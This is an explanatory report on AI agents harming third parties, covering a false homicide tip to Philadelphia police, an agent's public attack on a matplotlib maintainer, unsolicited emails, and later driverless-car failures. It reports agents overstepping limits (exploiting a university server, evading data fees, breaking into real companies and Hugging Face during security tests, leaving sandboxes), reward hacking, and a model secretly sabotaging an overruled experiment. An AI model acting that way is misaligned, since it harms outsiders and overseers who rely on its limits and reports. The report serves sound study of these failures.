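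An operator might tell an agent to "take initiative" so that it stops asking permission to rename files, without intending it to report anyone to the police. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman stressed that such reporting appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions, and was not possible in normal use. Anthropic also warned that an agent working from incomplete or misleading information could mistakenly suspect wrongdoing. An instruction meant only to reduce requests for permission could then lead the agent to accuse an innocent person.

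### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, during an internal test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. Its assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of the pages, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for people with information about a case.

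Claude filled in the form as though it were a witness. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes its claim to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The area was around a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect, according to MixNews' *Нейросеть Claude отправила полиции выдуманную информацию об убийстве* (2026). Claude left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allowed, although the Greek news site Reporter.gr reports that the message ended by asking the police to get in touch.

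Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in to accounts, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. MixNews reports that these instructions did not explicitly ban submitting forms.

This omission mattered because Anthropic had left the choice of task to the model, so nobody had decided in advance that a tip form was suitable for practice. Once the model had output "submit a tip" as the example task, it could not complete the task honestly, because it had no information about the killing. It could have picked a harmless task on the same page, such as finding the date of the crime, but the published instructions gave no reason to prefer either task.

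The blank fields are what one would expect if the agent was following the ban on personal data while inventing everything else. Anthropic's list did not prevent the tip, and it may also have made it anonymous, which would make it harder for police to check. This is an inference from the result, since a model that had no name to give might also have left the fields empty.

The rule against "anything destructive" arguably applied to the model's action. A false witness statement in a murder inquiry could waste investigators' time or raise a family's hopes, and "destructive" might reasonably cover that. But programmers usually use the word to mean deleting data or breaking a system, and submitting a false statement through a working form does neither. The rule therefore covered the harmful action under one plausible reading but not the other.

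The tip did very little damage. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that it was treated as spam and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets such information. The police say a person reviews every tip. They found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), and none was needed because the form was open to anyone. Anthropic took more than two months to find the incident. After the company reported it, the city still had to involve its lawyers, its technology office and the mayor's staff.

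The police spam filter stopped the tip, and Anthropic can take no credit for that. Volny.centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026) points out that the tip was unlike ordinary spam because it concerned a real murder and sounded as if it came from a witness. A police force with a weaker filter might have followed it up.

### Forms that should have stopped short

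Anthropic disclosed the tip, along with several other incidents, on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip falls under one of the document's four categories, Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The other cases in that category are useful for comparison because their instructions were apparently different.

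In one of them, the Los Angeles Times reports, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has not named the website. The model should have stopped in this case, whereas the Philadelphia instructions did not explicitly forbid submitting the form.

MixNews describes the government submissions as real forms that models sent in place of practice ones. That would be another kind of mistake. An instruction to complete a practice form is safe as long as the form isn't real, and its author may see no need to say what to do if it is.

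Some of the forms were apparently visa applications. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filled them out on the State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, none of which had been processed when reviewers found them. The article gives no source for its figures, but if they are right, the main risk was to consular staff and to the genuine applicants waiting behind the invented ones.

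Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. Training can produce that tendency, but the Philadelphia tip is a poor example of it, because the model had an open-ended assignment, a form that accepted whatever it typed, and no restriction to work around.

### MJ Rathbun and the personality file

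Unlike the instructions in the Philadelphia test, which had little to do with character, those for the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 described a strong character. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw and called itself MJ Rathbun, offered a small change to matplotlib, the charting library that Shambaugh maintains, to make some code run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project required that a human understand any AI-written contribution, and its maintainers had set this task aside for newcomers who wanted to learn.

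The agent then published a blog post about him, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the project's discussion. The post accused him of hypocrisy, citing similar speed improvements that the agent had found in his own past contributions. It also speculated about his motives, describing him as insecure and territorial. Shambaugh had applied a published policy to a piece of code, and the agent responded with a public personal attack that used his full name. The agent later published an apology.

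Later that month, someone claiming to be the operator anonymously released the agent's purported SOUL.md file. Its contents were fairly ordinary and in plain English. The file described the agent as a god of scientific programming and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it. Under the heading of real rules were two short prohibitions, on being an asshole and on leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

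That last line avoids the ambiguity of the park notice because the operator, or whoever wrote it, said outright that the list was complete. The rest of the file included an instruction for responding to rejection, "Don't back down." This is decent advice for a programmer whose correct bug fix has met a lazy objection, and that may be all the author had in mind. But Shambaugh objected that a human should do the task, and an agent can't answer that with a better benchmark. The instruction to push back still applied, and the agent had a named person to push back against.

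Still, one of the two prohibitions covers the attack on almost any reading. The agent was being an asshole when it published a stranger's supposed psychological failings because he declined its code. But that prohibition conflicted with several lines encouraging confrontation, and the agent may also have produced text that presented the attack as a brave stand against discrimination.

The operator described very light supervision. By this account, scheduled jobs had the agent look for projects, submit code and answer comments, while the operator sent it only brief replies. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied having ordered the attack or seen the post before it appeared, and said they reacted to the later complaints only by telling the agent to be more professional.

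This account comes entirely from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in appearing to have known nothing. The file could be incomplete or edited. Even if it is genuine, OpenClaw agents can alter their own SOUL.md, so the operator may not have written every line. Shambaugh has said he thinks the agent most likely wrote and published the attack by itself, because the account was active at regular intervals through several days and nights. But he couldn't rule out that the operator had prompted the attack, or that a human had written it while posing as an AI.

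The doubt affects how to classify the case. If the operator asked for a hostile post, this was misuse, and the wording of SOUL.md hardly matters. If the operator's account is true, the harm was unintended, though telling an agent to handle all its own disputes is a fairly ordinary kind of carelessness. This result doesn't require a technical trick. As Shambaugh pointed out, the file contains none of the elaborate text that people use to break through a model's safety training.

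### Unsolicited kindness

A pleasant goal and a polite character do not guarantee that an agent will avoid harming third parties. In the AI Village, an experiment that anyone can watch online, agents built on several companies' models pursue a shared goal, each with its own computer and email account. In December 2025, AI Digest, which runs the experiment, gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his life's work.

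Pike was furious and said so publicly. The programmer Simon Willison then went through the experiment's public logs and found that the agent had obtained Pike's address from the technical record of a code contribution on GitHub, where it is available but not displayed. Other well-known programmers had received similar messages.

Pike was, in a sense, the goal's intended beneficiary. But an act of kindness needs a recipient, and agents confined to computers have few ways to be kind to strangers other than writing to them. A person with the same assignment might also have thought of thanking a stranger, but then wondered whether an elderly engineer wanted a tribute from a machine. The goal also had no natural end, because the agents could always thank another programmer.

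Adam Binksmith, one of AI Digest's organisers, said that the agents had sent few emails until recently, and that giving them email accounts was part of finding out how well agents handle real-world tasks. He conceded that the team should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations while pursuing a goal about reducing poverty. AI Digest had already written about that episode, in which the agents planned about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, and many were not delivered because the agents had made up the addresses.

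After Pike complained, the organisers added an instruction not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith reported that the agents were complying and had changed their approach. He also thought the emails had wasted very little of anybody's time. That is probably true of each message but, as he more or less acknowledged, the sender was no longer the best judge of how much the recipients minded.

### Three different gaps

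The cases are easy to lump together as agents doing something nobody asked for, but the missing piece was different each time.

| | Philadelphia tip | MJ Rathbun | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the instructions | Invent and perform tasks on web pages | Contribute code, with a combative personality | Do random acts of kindness |
| Gap | No explicit ban on submitting forms | No guidance on taking a refusal well | No limit on contacting strangers |
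| What filled it | The form on the page | Lines about not backing down | The goal's need for recipients |
| Setting | Company's internal test on the live web | Individual's experiment on public projects | Public experiment with real email |

In Philadelphia, the instructions gave almost no reason to prefer one action to another, so the content of a random page had an outsized effect. MJ Rathbun's instructions favored a quite specific response once a human said no. The AI Village agents contacted strangers without a tempting form or a provocation, because doing so was a sensible way to pursue their goal.

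A reviewer who checks instructions before an agent runs and looks only for missing prohibitions might catch the first problem. To catch the second, the reviewer would have to ask what the more spirited lines in the personality description would mean during a dispute. To catch the third, the reviewer would have to ask who would be affected if the agent did exactly what the goal described, many times over.

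All three agents could also use the public web or email without a person approving each message. In a sealed test environment, the same instructions would have produced some odd text but affected no third parties.

### Would better wording have been enough?

The problem is partly that these instructions were badly written, and better ones would help. Volny.centrum.cz reports that Anthropic described the Philadelphia instructions as imprecise, and that they lacked clearer aims and an explicit ban on using other people's forms. The AI Village agents apparently stopped sending unsolicited email once they had an instruction not to. Adding a sentence is easy, and for an individual running an agent at home it may be the only safeguard available.

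Instruction writers have trouble knowing which sentence to add. The people who wrote the list had evidently thought about risk, since they covered purchases, accounts and personal data, but a ban on forms seemed obvious only after the Philadelphia incident. The next gap might be a live chat window. A literal ban on submitting forms would also block harmless actions, because a search box is technically a form, as is the control that sorts a shop's products by price. The ban would need to specify something like "forms that have an effect on other people", and the model would again have to judge which ones those are.

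O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* argues that nobody can encode reasonable rules for every possible situation, and that making and enforcing laws would be much easier if anybody could. Added rules can also conflict. A model told both to respect privacy and to avoid assisting crime has to choose between them when a user seems to be breaking the law. A longer list of prohibitions protects better against foreseen cases but makes the whole document harder to check, and Claude 4's system prompt was already as long as a book chapter.

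An author could instead write one broad principle. The rule that TechRadar's writer adopted after the gym case, to do nothing irreversible without asking, would cover a police tip, a published attack and an email. It's a better rule than any of the lists in these cases. But a broad rule works only if the model recognises what it covers. If the file is authentic, MJ Rathbun's instructions already contained a broad rule of sorts, the line about not being an asshole, when the agent wrote the post.

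The strongest evidence against relying on wording is the case in which Claude submitted government forms instead of stopping first. The instruction's author had apparently foreseen the danger and marked where the agent should halt, so the failure is hard to blame on a lack of foresight. Better phrasing might have made the instruction more effective, but only repeated runs with different versions could show by how much.

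Anthropic did more than rewrite the prompt. It stopped the automated process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times. MixNews reports that it also cut off internet access in all internal tests until it was satisfied that its safeguards and monitoring could reliably catch such actions, and the Los Angeles Times reports changes to the model's training.

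Scale is a good reason not to rely on an explicit ban alone. Suppose a ban would have stopped 99 of every 100 harmful submissions. That might be enough for a person who uses an agent a few times a week, but an automated test that reached 5,000 pages where the model would otherwise have submitted something would still send 50 forms. Removing the agent's ability to submit anything would stop all 50, but a model that can't submit forms can't do much of what people use agents for, and the purpose of the test, according to Volny.centrum.cz, was to see how the model coped on the real internet.

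## How training for task success teaches agents to work around refusals

Better wording helps most when an agent would have respected a limit it knew about. Sometimes, though, an agent meets a clear barrier, such as a fee, a login page or the boundary of a test system, and gets around it. Many of these barriers protect other people's property or privacy. Whether the agent stops depends on its learned policy, which comes partly from training that scores it on finishing tasks.

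### Attempt, score, adjustment

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. To make it useful as an agent, developers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks that software can mark, such as repairing a program or finding a figure on a website. They call each task, together with its tools and marking scheme, a training environment. One round of training has three steps:

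1. *Attempt.* The model tries the task many times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. *Score.* A program, or another model, marks each attempt. Often it checks only the result, for example whether the figure is correct.
3. *Adjustment.* The training software slightly changes the numbers inside the model, so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

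Suppose a model must find a hospital statistic, and the website that holds it refuses access. In 90 of 100 attempts, the model stops and reports the refusal. In 4 it finds the statistic in a public document, and in 6 it gets into the website without permission. The marking program gives 1 for the correct figure and 0 for anything else, and each training adjustment doubles the odds of an approach that scored 1 relative to one that scored 0.

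| Approach | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports the refusal | 90% | 22% | 1% |
| Finds a public document | 4% | 31% | 40% |
| Gets in without permission | 6% | 47% | 59% |

The score never favored breaking in over finding the public document, and throughout training there were six break-ins for every four attempts that found the document. But training made stopping rare, so both became more common. If the public document did not exist, more than 98% of attempts would be break-ins after ten rounds.

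A developer could subtract points for unauthorised entry, but only if the marking program can detect it. The developer could also give full marks for stopping when access is properly refused. The numbers here are invented, and real training covers many tasks at once. Training on one task also affects behaviour on others, so a model that learns to work around faulty exercises might later work around access restrictions on a third party's website.

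### Reward hacking and persistence

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning rewards by fooling the training process instead of completing the assigned task. The company found a mild instance in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

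Reward hacking overlaps with persistence, the habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic blamed persistence for most of the behaviors in its October report. iXBT.com's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) links the two, but they differ because persistence can produce a real success. An agent that runs a calculation on a server it has no right to use still completes the calculation. Its user gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain, while the harm falls on the server's owner. A developer who removed every false success from training would still have to deal with real successes that harm other people.

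### Workarounds on ordinary tasks

That calculation is a real case. According to iXBT.com, a university's scientific computing service kept returning an error during one of Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the site and used it to run the job anyway. Other cases in the October report follow the same pattern:

- A government agency charged for access to its data, and a model found a way to query the database without paying.
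- A practice copy of a government form failed to load, so a model went to the site with the real form and submitted that.
- Several models used free link-shortening services to get round a limit on the length of web addresses, which their own browsing tools imposed.

None of these tasks called for an attack. A person who got the university's error message would probably have written to the help desk, and one who ran into the fee would have paid it or asked their boss.

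The case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms instead of stopping first looks more like a mistake. The model had apparently expected another screen to follow. If so, it misjudged which step was the last, and the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that better wording wouldn't help. However, Anthropic cautions that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives.

AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incidents "had minimal real-world impact", though the organisations affected included the White House and other government agencies.

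OpenAI has had similar trouble with research tasks. In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI apologised in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), which calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

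Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a little-known German wiki during a web research task and used it as a message board, so the wiki's owners lost the use of their own pages. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 of the agents' posts, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident.

### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which developers measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In a common format called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a purpose-built machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests are designed to reward persistence, and testers usually switch off the filters that would block an attack in a released product.

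In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, this was very close to reward hacking, and Hugging Face was harmed because it was in the way of agents seeking information about their score.

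The UK AI Security Institute reported a different case on 4 August. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in 10 of 122 test runs. They included the attempt to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic notes, so an accidentally open connection can't explain them.

Anthropic's own break-ins began with a mistake by people. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding left them connected to the live internet. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Three incidents came to light in July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

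- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't capture its flag, came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and attacked it in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into another company's system instead. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

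A fourth incident, the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6, surfaced in August. The model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

### Was it the test or the model?

In July, Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which the model's own tendencies would be at fault. It argued that the models took real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", because they had been told there was no internet. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

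By September, Anthropic (2026) had changed its mind. It identified two recurring faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and *recklessness*, meaning that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

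The main evidence came from replaying the incidents. Researchers took the record of an incident up to a chosen step, edited the model's context, and let the model continue from there many times to see whether its actions changed.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all, they first showed fresh copies of the model each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of cases. The model could therefore recognise real systems, but it seldom did so during the task.

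Next the researchers added stronger evidence that the target was a real system, just before the model committed to publishing the package. This raised the share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. This counts against the July explanation, because if a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less frequent.

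The model never continued by the original route when it received a blunter message, a line of output that explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Reminders of the task's limits quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had received was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed that message. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the record of what a model has just been doing outweighs an instruction it received slightly earlier. A rule that an operator puts at the top of a long task may therefore lose its effect as the task goes on.

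Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it plainly identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. A firm note from the operator cut the share to zero. So this model mostly obeyed a refusal it could see, but almost never checked whether it had permission.

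The research model's apparent good conduct was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had backed off, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. This removes most of the reason Anthropic saw in July to be encouraged.

These methods have weaknesses. A replay starts from a record that already contains misconduct, which a model may simply continue, and other language models did much of the grading. Anthropic also looked for signs in the models' internal activity that their stated beliefs were insincere, and found only weak hints. The comparisons between edited and unedited records are more convincing than any single percentage.

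### The re-enactments

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents, with no real systems involved, to see how other models would behave from a fresh start. In these simulations, an AI model acting as an auditor invents the environment, supplies the results of the tested model's actions, and tries to draw out bad behavior.

One simulation was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs involved a model doing something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another simulation gave the model everyday programming and data work that it could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

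| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that Mythos 5 was an outlier and that its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better. That is a fair reading of the security exercise, although both successors still had higher rates there than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In the coding work, Mythos 5 was not unusual, since Sonnet 4.6 did worse and Opus 4.6 was about as bad. The clear improvement across generations is in ordinary coding, which probably matters more to most outsiders.

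The absolute rates mean little, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model's reasoning also correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. Anthropic still finds the behavior troubling, because a model that permits itself anything in a simulation could do real harm if it mistakes a real situation for one.

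### What the faulty tests still explain

The September assessment also attributes the incidents partly to the test environments. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner's systems had been sealed as intended. The prompts named no permitted targets, and they falsely stated that the agents had no internet access instead of instructing them not to use it. The company now asks its testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a connection is left open by mistake.

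The exercises also became impossible to complete, which made trouble more likely. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise shared its name with a real company.

An open internet connection put strangers within the models' reach, but the models kept going because of their learned policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered only the connection, stating that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." That is true of how the models reached the internet, but most of the assessment was about what they did once there. The connection was an accident in a test meant to be sealed, whereas an agent on a normal web task is given one on purpose.

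### Tracing the behavior back to training

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their willingness to leave a sandbox. To test what flawed training can do, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. It then placed this version in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and gave it a task that couldn't be completed honestly. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did.

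MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with similar results. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its other misconduct also rose sharply. In 12% of trials in one test, it sabotaged code meant to help detect such behavior.

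Both experiments used a high concentration of cheatable tasks, so they show that training on such tasks can produce this behavior. It is less clear whether the lower concentration in normal training did so, though it wasn't negligible. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

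But in the training of recent models, Anthropic's classifiers flagged biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of episodes, and the rate stayed level or fell as training went on. Based on the hospital example, we would expect a steady rise. The most common form, found in about 42% of the flagged episodes, was the argument that the tests wouldn't check for some forbidden shortcut. If training had consistently rewarded such arguments, they should have become more frequent. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

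A rarer pattern more closely resembles the Mythos 5 incident. In about 0.025% of that model's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the website was only a mock-up. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Many of these episodes came from tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The websites really were mock-ups, so nobody lost anything, but a model that practises mainly on mock-ups may be too quick to assume that a real website is one.

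As a remedy for working around refusals, Anthropic had designed training environments that block a normal task for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. In the hospital example, the attempts that stop would get the reward of 1. When researchers continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of these environments, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

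Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments but chose not to release it. Some weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the alternative, which had also been trained to avoid unnecessary questions, much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. The mistake is understandable, because users notice at once when an agent gives up too easily, but the people affected when it doesn't give up are not part of the conversation.

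Pressure to finish a task can't explain every workaround. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) simulated an AI laboratory in which a team had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret, even though obeying would have been the easiest way to complete the task. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though several often blocked the work openly without permission.

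The same researchers distinguish such acts from misconduct that a user requests. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a company founder's orders to send investors a doubtful figure and remove a suspicious payment from a spreadsheet. The investors were third parties who stood to lose money, but the harm came from the model obeying the founder. Training a model to accept every refusal might not make it any better at refusing such orders.

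### How far the results reach ordinary products

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to act as they did in the break-ins during ordinary use, where nobody has told them to attack anything. Its products also have filters that the tests lacked. Anthropic ran the three main incidents through its cyberattack filters and found that they would have stopped all three. A separate check for risky actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, partly because those looked like a normal exercise.

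These are good reasons to expect fewer break-ins from products, but they concern what surrounds the model. According to the July report, the models in the tests had kept their usual safety training. Switching off the filters revealed the models' learned policy but didn't change it, and customers get models with that same policy, with the filters on.

Workarounds on ordinary tasks are better evidence about products than the spectacular intrusions are, because cyberattack filters respond most readily to instructions that describe an attack. No one had asked for an attack when a model ran its calculation on a university's server or reached paid data without paying, and the coding simulations had nothing to do with security either. All of this evidence still comes from tests, simulations and companies' own use, and none of it measures how often customers' agents work around refusals.

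Lynch and colleagues caution that they deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, often adjusting the details to the models they were working with. The same caution applies to every simulated rate here. Twenty runs per model can show that a behavior recurs, but not which model is worst. A low rate may mean only that nobody has yet found the setup that would raise it.

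## Harm to the public from driverless cars and pricing software

Most of the evidence about language-model agents comes from tests, but driverless taxis and pricing programs are already in commercial use. The third parties are road users for the taxis and the seller's customers for the pricing programs.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash in a commissioned report. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator, with many passages blacked out.

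The car was following a sensible standing rule. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to every collision in a way meant to minimise further risk and disruption. Often the car would pull over out of traffic, and otherwise it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. Staying put has its own dangers. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) mentions that Waymo's taxis blocked other cars when they froze during a San Francisco power cut.

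The timeline below is Exponent's, with some details from an independent analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

- *2.9 seconds before:* A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at about 22 mph as she crossed against the signal. Its driver later fled.
- *0.78 seconds before:* She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it.
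- *0.25 seconds before:* The car, now at 19.1 mph, began to brake and steer.
- *Impact:* The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then ran over her.
- *1.78 seconds after:* The car came to a stop.
- *1.83 seconds after:* It began to pull over.
- *8.8 seconds after:* It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software misjudged where the woman was, so it classified the impact as a side collision. That classification triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

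Exponent found that the collision software treated anything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so the error about the woman's position affected its response, but the failure to recognise her as a person did not. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

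Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car, which sped up while she was crossing its lane and tracked both her and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided contact altogether. A human could hardly have reacted so quickly, but faster reactions are one of the industry's main arguments for replacing human drivers.

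Koopman also criticises the idea behind the rule, which is that the car should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. He argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

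Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, which was filed alongside Exponent's, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of Cruise's driving. Cruise could therefore have driven for years without learning from experience that the rule was dangerous, and to find out sooner it would have had to imagine a person under the car and test for that case.

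Smith (2024) points out that the investigation was not fully independent, since the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. But its central finding, that the software selected the wrong response, is unfavorable to both companies.

### A rule about not holding up buses

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, had a rule that was supposed to help buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that its cars avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In Texas, drivers must also stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, the two requirements sometimes collided:

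1. A Waymo car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other vehicles were about to do, and calculated that the car was in the way of one of them.
3. The rule about priority vehicles then took precedence, and the car drove past the bus.

The rule hadn't caused this problem until an August software release changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the rule began to apply in situations where it shouldn't have. A reviewer reading only the rule would have found nothing new. Similarly, Cruise's instruction to pull over was reasonable for a side collision, which is what the software had wrongly detected.

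Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, fixed the fault in updates between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. But in one of the 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

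### After the software change

The violations continued after the update, with at least four in Austin by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by then the district had counted 23 in all, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts before the August release, so the recalled fault may not explain all of its cases.

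The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one of the later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

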